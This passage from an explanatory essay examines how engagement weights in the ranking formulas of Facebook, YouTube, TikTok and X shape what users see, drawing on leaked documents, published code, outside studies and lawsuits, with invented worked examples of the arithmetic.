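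In 2019, data scientists found that the angry reaction was "much more frequent" on misinformation about politics and health, toxic political posts, low-quality political news and anti-vaccine content. The haha and wow reactions were also more common on toxic posts and misinformation. Other researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. One team of data scientists wrote that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news". Publishers and political parties complained that the approach rewarded negative posts.

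These findings explain why a higher weight on anger or reshares would be expected to promote worse content, but they don't measure how much more of it people saw as a result. Better evidence came when Facebook lowered the weights. In tests, reducing downstream MSI for political and health posts curbed the spread of false content, and users saw less misinformation after Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero in September 2020.

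The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the Post's headline exaggerated the role of anger, since people clicked "love" far more often. The Post's own figures support this. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points for each "angry" or "love" and one for each "like", the weekly totals were about 2 billion points for "angry", 55 billion for "love" and 63 billion for "like". Across Facebook as a whole, the fivefold weight did much more to promote posts that people loved than posts that angered them.

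But a ranking formula compares individual posts, and the angry clicks were not spread evenly. If they were concentrated on political and misleading posts, the weight could have greatly changed how those posts ranked while hardly affecting the feed as a whole. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the angry weight made the whole feed angry, but it doesn't rule out serious effects on political news.

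### How a reward for conversation became a reward for anger

The basic problem was that the formula counted actions without regard to what people meant by them. An "angry" reaction might mean that the viewer disliked the post, or that she agreed with it and was angry about its subject. Posts about animals rescued from cruel owners, for example, drew many angry reactions. A comforting comment earned the same number of points as a threatening one of the same length.

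The length rule may have made this worse. "Happy birthday!" has too few words to count as significant, so it earned 15 points, while a longer comment insulting someone earned 30. Facebook had wanted to encourage back-and-forth discussion, but arguments also tend to produce replies, and each long reply earned another 30 points before the relationship multiplier.

Resharing then compounded the effect. The following example uses the points from the table with invented probabilities, and omits the relationship multipliers to keep the arithmetic short. Post A is a friend's photo. Post B is a divisive article whose reactions are all angry.

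| | P(like) | P(reaction) | P(long comment) | P(bare reshare) | Direct score | Score with downstream viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.755 | 0.774 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.950 | 1.900 |

The direct score for B is 0.05 + 5 × 0.04 + 30 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.95, which is already about a quarter higher than the photo's score. Most of it comes from comments, although only one viewer in 50 writes one.

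Now suppose that each reshare shows the post to 25 more people, who behave like the first viewer. Each viewer of B then leads on average to 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 further viewers, who lead to 0.25 more, and so on. Including the first viewer, the total approaches 2, so B's score doubles to 1.90. Each viewer of A, the photo, leads to only 0.025 further viewers, so its score barely changes. B now has almost two and a half times the score of A.

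As in the earlier example of the photo and the complaint, correcting the weight on anger is not enough. If anger earns no points, B's direct score falls to 0.75, just below the photo's 0.755. But B's total score, which includes downstream viewers, is still 1.50, about twice the photo's 0.774. Facebook's actual calculation of downstream interactions was surely more complicated, but any formula that adds up interactions along a chain will favour posts that people pass on.

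Facebook's safeguards did not reliably keep such posts from ranking high. The company could halve the score of a post that its systems classified as harmful. Most posts scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as much as a billion. A post with that score would still be at the top of the feed after its score was halved. One employee called it a "scary thought" that these "civic demotions" were not working.

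Users' behavior was also part of the mechanism. The formula contained no instruction to promote anger, and it would have done little harm if people had mostly commented on posts they were glad to see. Narayanan argues that many problems blamed either on algorithms or on human nature come from the interaction between the two. The MSI case fits his description well, because people already tended to argue and the weights gave wider distribution to the posts they argued about.

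### Evidence from outside the company

Outside researchers could see how much people engaged with public posts, but not what Facebook showed each user or why. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) summarised one of the earliest studies, a March 2019 report by NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media. Engagement in the first months of 2019 was 50% higher than in 2018. Stories on abortion, religion and guns drew a lot of engagement, and "angry" was the most common reaction to political content.

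These figures are weak evidence that MSI increased engagement. Most of 2018 came after the launch, so the 50% rise compares two periods under the new system. Engagement was only about 10% higher than in 2017, the last year before the launch. NewsWhip had no group of users on the old algorithm to compare with, and Nieman Lab acknowledged that the same content might have risen anyway.

In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw tried more carefully to isolate the update's effect. He used data on American users' engagement with news articles from 2017 to 2019, which Meta, Facebook's parent company, supplied through Social Science One. The gap in engagement between unreliable and reliable outlets was stable until the update took effect, then jumped. A reliability threshold predicted well which outlets gained engagement (those below it) and which lost it (those above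 it).

Shaw attributes this to homophily, the degree to which users see posts from people who share their views. He estimates that each 1% rise in homophily widened the gap between unreliable and reliable articles by 0.41%, and made people 0.46% more inclined to engage with news from their own side than with news from the other. The average divisiveness of shared articles rose by 0.05%. This last figure is less certain because a language model estimated how divisive the articles were.

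Shaw's estimates treat the update as an outside shock to homophily, the like-mindedness of users' networks. This works only if the update affected news engagement solely through homophily, which is doubtful, because Facebook also raised the points for comments and reshares and showed fewer posts from Pages. Some of the effect that Shaw attributes to like-minded networks may therefore come from the changed points. The sudden jump at launch is good evidence that the update as a whole favoured unreliable news, but it can't show which weight was responsible.

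*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) found that posts by local Republican parties received twice as many total shares as those by local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, even though the Democrats posted more. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that engagement with the Republican pages had clearly risen by the autumn of 2018, with no such rise on Twitter. This gives some further support to the algorithm change as the cause, because it makes a general surge in Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation. But Facebook and Twitter had different users, and Reuning said that nobody could establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

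Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected the lists of pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed and retrieved posts from a tenth of those pages and groups. They report that the 2018 update sharply increased the political share of these posts, because the number of non-political posts fell rather than because the number of political posts rose. Their data cover what pages and groups published, not what Facebook showed users. The update may have caused the fall indirectly, by leading non-political publishers to stop posting, or the fall may have had an unrelated cause.

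Some outside evidence matches the changes in weights less closely. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) compares trends in news engagement with Facebook's ranking updates. It finds the observed trends harder to reconcile with the 2020 update, which reduced weights, especially on reshares, than with the 2018 update. Events such as the pandemic and the presidential election in 2020 can change what people share more than new weights do.

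### Meta's reply

Facebook disputed the accounts of MSI. A spokeswoman told CNN that the change was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She said a "significant amount of internal and external research" had gone into it. The company had run three tests on some of its users before launch, with MSI at different strengths, and had continued to refine the formula in response to research and feedback.

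The survey of 69,000 people supports the claim about research, and there is no reason to doubt the tests took place. The published accounts of what they measured cover interactions, daily use, revenue and time, but no pre-launch measure of misinformation or hostility. A test before launch can also miss changes that take months, such as publishers learning what the new system rewards.

Spokesman Andy Stone rejected the larger charge: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He said partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lena Pietsch, the company's director of policy communications, added that polarization was falling in some other countries where internet and Facebook use had increased. In its statement to Fox Business, reported in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, Facebook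 also defended the purpose of MSI, citing research that meaningful contact with friends and family on the platform was better for well-being than the alternative. It pointed to new tests to reduce political content as a sign that it was still making changes.

Political polarization had been rising since the 1970s, which is a fair answer to anyone who blames MSI for political division in general. But the internal researchers made a narrower claim, that the new weights gave hostile and misleading posts more reach than they would otherwise have had. That could be true despite the earlier rise in polarization, and even if the extra reach had no measurable effect on anybody's politics. Shaw's results also concern the narrower claim, since he measures how people engaged with news and assumes that their underlying political views stayed fixed.

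Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to accepting the criticism. He said that people would find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and reduce the problems. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, said the company was working to reduce the distribution of content that caused negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions. Neither denied that the weights could promote such posts.

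### How far to trust the leaked documents

In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of "cherry-picking selective quotes" from leaked material. He denied that Facebook ignored inconvenient research, and argued that the drawbacks of a proposed fix can outweigh its benefits, so declining to adopt one does not prove bad faith. He did not dispute the point values, and Lever later confirmed to the Post that the weight on the angry reaction was still zero.

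His complaint about selection has some force. Haugen chose which files to copy from those she could reach. Her lawyers gave redacted versions to Congress, a consortium of 17 news organisations obtained those, and reporters picked the passages that made news. Gizmodo later published redacted versions of some files, but Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, describe the collection as "fragmented". Gizmodo's release also omits two parts of a series of notes explaining MSI because they contained sensitive information.

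The documents were also the work of individual employees, who were often arguing for something. A reporter could truthfully quote one May 2018 presentation, "Is Ranking Good?", for or against ranked feeds. It described the evidence in their favour as "extensive, and nearly universal", but argued that ranking discouraged personal sharing by removing the downside of having friends one didn't care about. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

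Haugen's choice of which documents to copy matters much less for some questions than for others. A note listing the points for the first half of 2018 is good evidence of what the points were, whatever else was in the archive, and a dated warning proves that somebody gave it. It is harder to judge how common such warnings were, because staff who thought the change was going well had less reason to write memos about it, and Haugen had less reason to copy any they did write. It is harder still to judge the size of the harm from correlations between angry clicks and bad posts. Cameron and colleagues list files on an internal experiment that followed an adjustment to MSI in mid-2018 and examined how users responded. Such experiments, together with the full results of the three tests before launch, would be much better evidence of what the weights did than another memo about outrage.

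## Shifting weight from clicks to viewing time

YouTube changed what its recommendations rewarded six years before Facebook adopted MSI, because people were clicking on videos they didn't want to watch. Until 2012, YouTube designed its search results and suggested videos to drive views. An uploader could get a view with a misleading title or a suggestive thumbnail, even if the viewer left within seconds.

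In March 2012, YouTube switched its suggested videos to watch time, the time people spend viewing. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a blog post from that August, it said it now favoured videos that lengthened a viewer's whole session, including the time spent on the videos watched next. YouTube took more viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and said the extra viewing would also bring creators more revenue. It made the same change to search in October and summed up the early results as "less clicking, more watching".

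A rise in watch time shows that the change did what its designers intended but, as in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, it can't show that viewers were better off. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* repeats the company's claim that watch time grew 50% a year after the switch, but new users and new videos would have produced some of that growth under any ranking, so this longer trend is even weaker evidence.

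### How the model counted minutes

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes how YouTube later built watch time into its ranking model. Engineers weight each clicked example in the training data by how long the person watched, and give each unclicked example a weight of one. This changes what the model learns to predict, so it is not strictly a reweighting of the ranking formula.

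Suppose YouTube shows a video N times, k people click, and they watch for T minutes in total. An ordinary click model would estimate the odds of a click as k / (N − k). With the time weights, it estimates T / (N − k) instead. When clicks are rare, N − k is close to N, so this is close to T / N, the average viewing time per showing. This average equals the probability of a click times the average viewing time after a click.

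The table uses invented figures for three videos, each shown 1,000 times.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched per click | Minutes per showing | Odds the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-minute clip with a misleading thumbnail | 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.056 |
| 4-minute repair guide | 60 | 3.5 | 0.21 | 0.223 |
| 30-minute compilation | 40 | 8 | 0.32 | 0.333 |

Ranking by clicks puts the misleading clip first. Ranking by viewing time puts it last, as YouTube wanted, but also puts the compilation above the guide, although viewers watched 88% of the guide and only 27% of the compilation. Someone with a dripping tap may have got everything she needed from the guide in under four minutes.

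It was clear from the start that ranking by viewing time favors longer videos. In *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012), Tubefilter welcomed the possibility that a 20-minute film could outrank a far more popular six-second clip of a man running into a wall. One full viewing of the film adds as much viewing time as 200 of the clip. YouTube told creators that padding their videos wouldn't necessarily help, since a longer video has to hold people's attention. That is true of padding that drives viewers away early, but the compilation in the table still wins despite losing most of its audience's interest.

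Ranking by the percentage watched would favour the guide, but also very short videos, which are easier to finish. Some creators were already trimming their videos in 2012 to try to raise their retention rate. A better correction compares viewing time with what is normal for videos of similar length. If people usually watch 2 minutes of a 4-minute video and 10 minutes of a 30-minute one, the guide is 75% above its norm and the compilation is 20% below. This corrects for length, but not for time that people wish they had spent elsewhere.

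### Adding satisfaction to the score

By April 2019 YouTube was working on a new measure called "quality watch time", according to Fortune (2019). The company used such measures to decide how to pay staff as well as how to rank videos. Critics inside and outside YouTube had blamed the focus on watch time for some of its problems with toxic videos.

The formula had broadened by the time Google engineers Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019) published *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*. Their model predicts both engagement, such as clicks and time watched, and satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals of a recommendation. The engineers combine these predictions by "weighted multiplication" and tune the weights by hand.

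The paper gives no equation, but the weights presumably act as exponents, since multiplying every video's score by the same constant would not change the order:

score = P(click)^a × E(time)^b × P(like)^c

Suppose two videos are equally likely to attract a click. The first has an expected viewing time of 10 minutes and a 2% chance of a like, and the second has 5 minutes and 4%. With b and c both at 1, they tie. Raising c to 2 gives the second video twice the score of the first. In a product, the effect of doubling a prediction depends only on its exponent, so a rare action can affect the ranking without the huge weight it would need in a sum.

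YouTube also surveys viewers to help its system understand "satisfaction, not just watch time", according to its Help page, as quoted in OutlierKit's *YouTube Satisfaction Signals*. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, then a vice president of engineering, wrote that only videos rated four or five stars count towards "valued watchtime". A model estimates the ratings of viewers who did not answer. YouTube has not published how much weight its ranking gives the survey answers, so outsiders can't tell whether they often change the order of videos or only decide between videos with nearly equal scores.

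By 2024 YouTube had replaced its hand-built formula with a small neural network. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, whose main goal is long-term "user satisfaction on watches". YouTube launched it on the page where people watch videos, then on the home page and on Shorts, its feed of short videos. Compared with the old formula, the first version raised YouTube's satisfaction measure by 0.21% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%).

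The system credits a video with the satisfaction expected after a click, minus the satisfaction expected if the viewer ignored the page's suggestions, since she might still come back later through the home page. When the engineers removed this subtraction as a test, satisfaction from the watch page's recommendations rose by 0.2%, which would have looked like a success to a team measuring only that page, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%.

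However, the subtraction covers only what the viewer would otherwise get from YouTube. It leaves out the value of sleep, homework and everything else she might do instead, which Kleinberg and colleagues call W. A system can therefore become much better at comparing videos without getting better at predicting when she would rather stop.

### The 2019 cut in borderline recommendations

Satisfaction ratings can also miss harmful misinformation, because someone who believes a video about a fake cure may watch to the end and give it five stars. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of the videos on the site. YouTube used human evaluators to train classifiers that identify such videos, so it could demote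 them without changing the weight on viewing time.

That December, YouTube reported that recommendations were producing 70% less watch time on this material, on average, among people in the United States who weren't subscribed to the channels. The figure excludes subscribers and anyone who arrived by search or from another website. YouTube also defined "borderline" and measured the drop itself.

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) provided a partial outside check in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*. Over 15 months, they collected more than 8 million recommendations without logging in, starting from over 1,000 popular channels. They found that conspiracy videos became about 40% less common among the recommendations after the announcement. This measures how often YouTube suggested such videos, not how long people watched them, so it can't confirm the 70% figure.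 It does support the direction of the change, and it comes from a team that included one of YouTube's best-known critics, Chaslot, a former engineer at the company.

### Did YouTube lead people to extreme videos?

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the charge famous in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018). After she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube recommended white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. When she watched Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders on another account, it recommended left-wing conspiracy theories. She suspected that the algorithm, built to hold attention, made these recommendations because people are drawn to content more extreme than what they started with. The mechanism is plausible, but we can't tell from one person's recommendations how common the pattern was.

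In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) looked for evidence of radicalization in 330,925 videos from 349 channels. They traced people through more than 72 million comments and found that many who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented on milder channels. They could also reach extreme channels by following YouTube's recommendations, though mostly its recommendations of channels rather than videos. But they couldn't see what YouTube had recommended to the commenters, who may have moved towards the far right for other reasons.

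Records of what people watched weakened the case that YouTube's recommendations lead people to extremist videos. *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2021) followed 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. It found that far-right videos had a small audience, and it found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused people to watch them. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded the browsing of 1,181 people in 2020, including the recommendations they saw. Viewing of extremist channels was concentrated among people who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or followed links from elsewhere, and YouTube rarely recommended the channels to people who did not subscribe.

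These studies don't separate the effect of the viewer's choices from the effect of the algorithm. In *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues separated the two by using automated accounts. Several accounts began by watching the same videos as a real person. One then kept following that person's choices, while the others followed fixed rules, such as always taking the next suggestion or picking one at random. The difference between the first account and the others estimates what the person's own choices added.

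On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than those that copied real people, and the gap was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside the video lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos, while the home page changed more slowly.

Haroon and colleagues (2023) ran an audit with 100,000 trained automated accounts. They found that recommendations did not become meaningfully more ideologically extreme as the accounts kept following them, but the share from channels the researchers classed as problematic did grow. That share never passed 2.5%, yet about 36% of the accounts received at least one recommendation from such a channel.

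YouTube does not seem to have routinely turned ordinary viewers into extremists in the years these studies cover. But the studies don't show whether watch time was a bad objective. The bot study came after the 2019 demotion, and a bot that copies someone's history can't show whether years of recommendations helped form that person's tastes. Nobody outside YouTube has compared users under the old and new objectives between 2012 and 2016, so the effect of giving time more weight in those years remains unknown.

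### Short videos and compulsive use

In a short-video feed, the next video starts by itself, so the viewer no longer has to click. This removes much of the clickbait problem, but it also removes a sign that she chose the video. Viewing time starts to accumulate before she has decided whether to watch, and stopping takes more effort than continuing. TikTok's leaked formula included a term for playtime, so a feed design that makes stopping harder could also inflate the playtime that counts toward a video's ranking.

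Some of the most direct claims about compulsive use come from a lawsuit against TikTok by Kentucky's attorney general, which quoted the company's internal documents. In October 2024 NPR and Kentucky Public Radio read passages of the complaint that hadn't been properly redacted. According to the complaint, TikTok had determined that watching 260 videos was enough to form a habit, and that could take under 35 minutes. The complaint also said TikTok's research linked compulsive use to anxiety and poorer memory, among other problems. In one test, a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after an hour cut their average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok replied that the complaint cherry-picked misleading quotes and took old documents out of context. The passages are allegations selected by a plaintiff, and a link between compulsive use and anxiety doesn't show which causes the other.

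On 6 November 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's For You feed breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission believes the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' express requests to see less of something. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the case concerns the risk that repeated recommendations trap people in sequences of content about sadness, isolation or body image.

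Suppose, as an invented example of how that can happen, that a video earns one point for each predicted second of viewing. The system predicts that a teenager will watch a dieting video for 40 seconds and a cooking video for 15. She presses "not interested" on dieting, which subtracts 20 points from dieting videos. The dieting video still ranks higher, with 20 points to the cooking video's 15. If each second earned half a point, the dieting video would score 0 and the cooking video 7.5.

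The Commission suggests going further and disabling viewing time as a signal. That could mean only deleting the time term from the formula, or also hiding past viewing from the prediction models. If only the term were deleted, a model that predicts likes partly from what a user lingered on would still let viewing time shape the feed. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. TikTok can respond before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

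Earlier preliminary findings, from February 2026, concerned addictive design more broadly, including autoplay and personalised recommendations. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's concern that endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok rejected those findings too. A feed could have endless scrolling without ranking by viewing time, or the reverse, so a remedy for one may not change the other.

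The best-known American case was also mainly about features other than ranking. *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026) reports that on 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn of the risks. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as Kaley, had used YouTube since she was six. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% (KIOS, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026).

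In the social media addiction trial of Meta and Google, the plaintiff's lawyers pointed to endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, the court told jurors to disregard the content of what she saw, because American law shields platforms from liability for what users post. That instruction gave jurors little basis for judging a ranking formula, which mainly affects which videos a person sees. They had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, so the verdict can't show how much of the harm, if any, came from a weight on viewing time.

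Meta blamed her troubled home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had averaged about one minute a day on Shorts since the feed began. That is a good answer to a claim about Shorts, but Shorts launched only in 2020, and the average doesn't cover her use of the rest of YouTube as a small child. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and by mid-July both companies had appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

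## Forecasting effects from published code and weights

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major platform that has published the weights in its ranking formula. It did so in March 2023 and August 2026, and released code without the weights in between. Outsiders know Facebook's weights only from leaks, and YouTube has never published its own. X's releases are the best available test of how much someone can predict about a feed from its formula.

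### The weights of March 2023

On 31 March 2023 Twitter released much of the code behind For You, the ranked feed that people see when they open the app. The code did not contain the weights. Narayanan explained in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that staff change the weights often, so Twitter stored them elsewhere and had to publish them separately. Every weight in the main code had a default value of zero, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an independent guide to the release.

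In Twitter's published ranking formula, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75. Negative feedback had a weight of −74 and a report −369. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, quotes Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, who noticed on the day of the release that the emphasis on replies made the formula very similar to Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) formula.

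Even simple comparisons between these numbers went wrong. Messing wrote that a reply was worth 27 reposts, and Engadget repeated the figure three years later. With the weights above, a reply is worth 27 likes but only 13.5 reposts. Messing may have confused likes with reposts, or he may have read an earlier version of the file, which Narayanan noted Twitter had already updated once.

Other readers misunderstood what parts of the code were for. Some claimed that Twitter was pushing down tweets about Ukraine, but Messing traced the rule to Spaces, Twitter's live audio product. Others presented settings from a search tool as ranking weights. The code also labelled tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, and by prominent Democrats and Republicans. Twitter used these labels in its system for evaluating experiments, so they are evidence of what staff monitored but don't show that the formula favoured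 anyone. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* nevertheless describes the earlier code as revealing "preferences for Elon Musk's posts", a stronger claim than the code Messing describes can support.

### Code without weights

In January 2026 X released the code of a new system, which predicts users' actions with a transformer, the type of neural network that powers chatbots. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the guide released with the code, says the score was still a weighted combination of predictions. But X withheld the weights "for security reasons", Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported. Musk had promised in 2023 to update the public code when the weights changed, and Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* concluded that X had not kept the promise.

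X published a larger release on 15 May, again without the values. Roberg (2026), in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found more than 60 settings that the code used by name but never defined. He argued that the names alone were valuable to rival companies, because they show which settings X considers worth having, and a rival with its own users can work out its own values. The names are much less useful for predicting what X's users will see.

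The May code did show which actions counted for a post and which counted against it. *X just open sourced its algorithm* lists 15 positive actions and four negative ones (not interested, block, mute and report). From this list alone, a reader can be sure that one post will score higher than another if it has a higher prediction for every positive action and a lower one for every negative action. Few pairs of posts meet this condition. The holiday photo and the political complaint in the earlier example did not, so their order depended on the weights.

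A positive action can also have a weight of zero. The May list includes visits to the author's profile, but their weight was zero in August. X may have changed it after May.

After X released code in January, one post with more than 350,000 views told users that X would reward conversation. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that people giving such advice "can't possibly draw those conclusions from what was released". The August weights did favour replies over likes, so the advice may have been right, but the January code was not enough to support it.

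### The weights of August 2026

On 13 August 2026 X published the weights and much more of the code. Three accounts of the repository agree on the main values: a Russian news report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026); JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*; and a marketing agency's guide, *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026).

The largest positive weight, 20, was for copying a post's link to share it. A reply, a quote and a direct message each had a weight of 5, following the author had 4, a repost had 1 and a like had 0.5. According to a comment in the code, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often people take it. A copied link has a high weight partly because it is rare, so the weights don't show that X values one as much as 40 likes.

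The table applies some of the August weights to one viewer and one post. The predictions are invented.

| Action | Weight | Prediction | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.05 | +0.025 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.005 | +0.005 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.004 | +0.020 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.0005 | +0.010 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 10 seconds | +0.040 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.0004 | −0.017 |
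| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 |

Copying the link has 40 times the weight of a like but adds less than half as much to the score. Viewing time has the smallest weight in the table but makes the largest contribution because, like playtime in TikTok's formula, it is measured in seconds. JOPR warns that the real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions, so the table doesn't prove that viewing time dominates X's feed, but the small weight doesn't rule it out.

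In 2023 Narayanan was glad that the formula seemed to have no term for lingering on a post, because such a term promotes "trashy content" that people stare at but would never choose to share. By August 2026 X's formula had one, so even a correct judgement about the formula can go out of date.

### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

On the day of the August release, Malk told X users in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that one report could destroy a whole post. Others divided 234 by 0.5 and claimed that a single report cancels 468 likes. According to Antipov, the claim spread so quickly that X's developers added a correction to the code the next day.

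The division is correct, but the formula multiplies each weight by the probability that one particular viewer will take the action, not by the number of likes or reports. If someone else has already reported a post, the formula does not subtract 234 points from its score. In the table, the viewer has a 0.0001 chance of reporting the post, which contributes −0.0234. This roughly cancels the 0.025 contributed by her 0.05 chance of liking it.

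According to X's correction, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. The report weight of −234 is 468 times the size of the like weight, so on average the report term cancels less than 468 ÷ 1,000, or about 47%, of what the like term adds. With a weight of −1, reports would have almost no effect on the ranking.

The weight can still decide how a post ranks for a viewer who is unusually likely to report it. A 1% chance of a report contributes −2.34, which outweighs a guaranteed like and a guaranteed repost combined. The people spreading the claim were right that the term can push a post far down the ranking, but it does so only for viewers with a high enough predicted chance of reporting it.

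Real reports matter indirectly, because the model learns from them. According to code comments described by Antipov, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and it counts for ranking only if the user came across the post in the home feed. This would weaken a campaign in which people share a link in a group chat and all report the post. But JOPR cautions that coordinated reports could still influence training, moderation or safety systems outside the formula.

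People had made the same mistake with the 2023 weights, although the documentation published that year already defined each term as a predicted probability. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* equates one reply that the post's author engages with to 150 likes. It also says that 50 angry replies would score higher than 50 supportive ones, even though it reports that the formula gives all replies the same weight. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a University of Graz researcher critical of X, also described the 2023 system to Engadget as one that counted actual likes and shares.

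Counts do enter the system at an earlier stage. Messing explains that the 2023 model used a tweet's early engagement to make its predictions, and that this information came to dominate as more of it arrived. A hundred real likes could therefore raise the predicted chance of another. The size of the increase depends on the trained model, and we can't work it out from the weight on likes.

### How the weights had changed by December

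X has kept updating the repository since August, so outsiders can follow changes in the weights. The most detailed record comes from the X user ThePeterMick, who reads each release with the help of the chatbot Claude and described the latest changes in early December in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The December values below come from this thread alone, so they are less certain than the August ones.

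According to the thread, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. Each of the first two changes increased its magnitude by exactly 10%. The weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period. The table's "in likes" columns are calculated by dividing each weight by the weight on a like at the time.

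| Action | August weight | In likes | December weight | In likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 | 0.708 | 1 |
| Copy link | 20 | 40 | 20 | 28.2 |
| Direct message | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Follow author | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | −86.4 | −55.72 | −78.7 |
| Mute author | −58.8 | −117.6 | −58.8 | −83.1 |
| Report | −234 | −468 | −234 | −330.5 |

Whether X made the "not interested" penalty harsher depends on which user actions earn a post its points. The penalty grew by 29% in absolute terms, but the weight of a like grew by 42%, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of 86.4 likes to 78.7. The weight of a copied link did not change, so the penalty rose from the equivalent of 2.16 copied links to 2.79.

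Suppose, with invented probabilities, that post A gets all its points from likes, with P(like) at 0.08, and post B gets all its points from copied links, with P(copy link) at 0.002. Each has a 0.0008 chance of a "not interested" click. Both posts score 0.0054 with the August weights. With the December weights, A rises to 0.0121 and B falls to −0.0046. The larger penalty for "not interested" clicks lowers both scores, but the larger weight on likes more than offsets it for A.

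The report weight stayed at −234 throughout, but the chance of a report counted for 29% less relative to the chance of a like in December than in August. Someone watching only for changes to the safety penalties would have missed this, which is why it is risky to look at one line of the file alone.

### Why a doubled score does not mean doubled reach

In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of posts from paying Twitter Blue subscribers by two to four. Narayanan warned that it would be "completely incorrect" to read this as two to four times the reach. He argued that the increase could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet. Only Twitter could know the actual increase, and only if it had run an A/B test.

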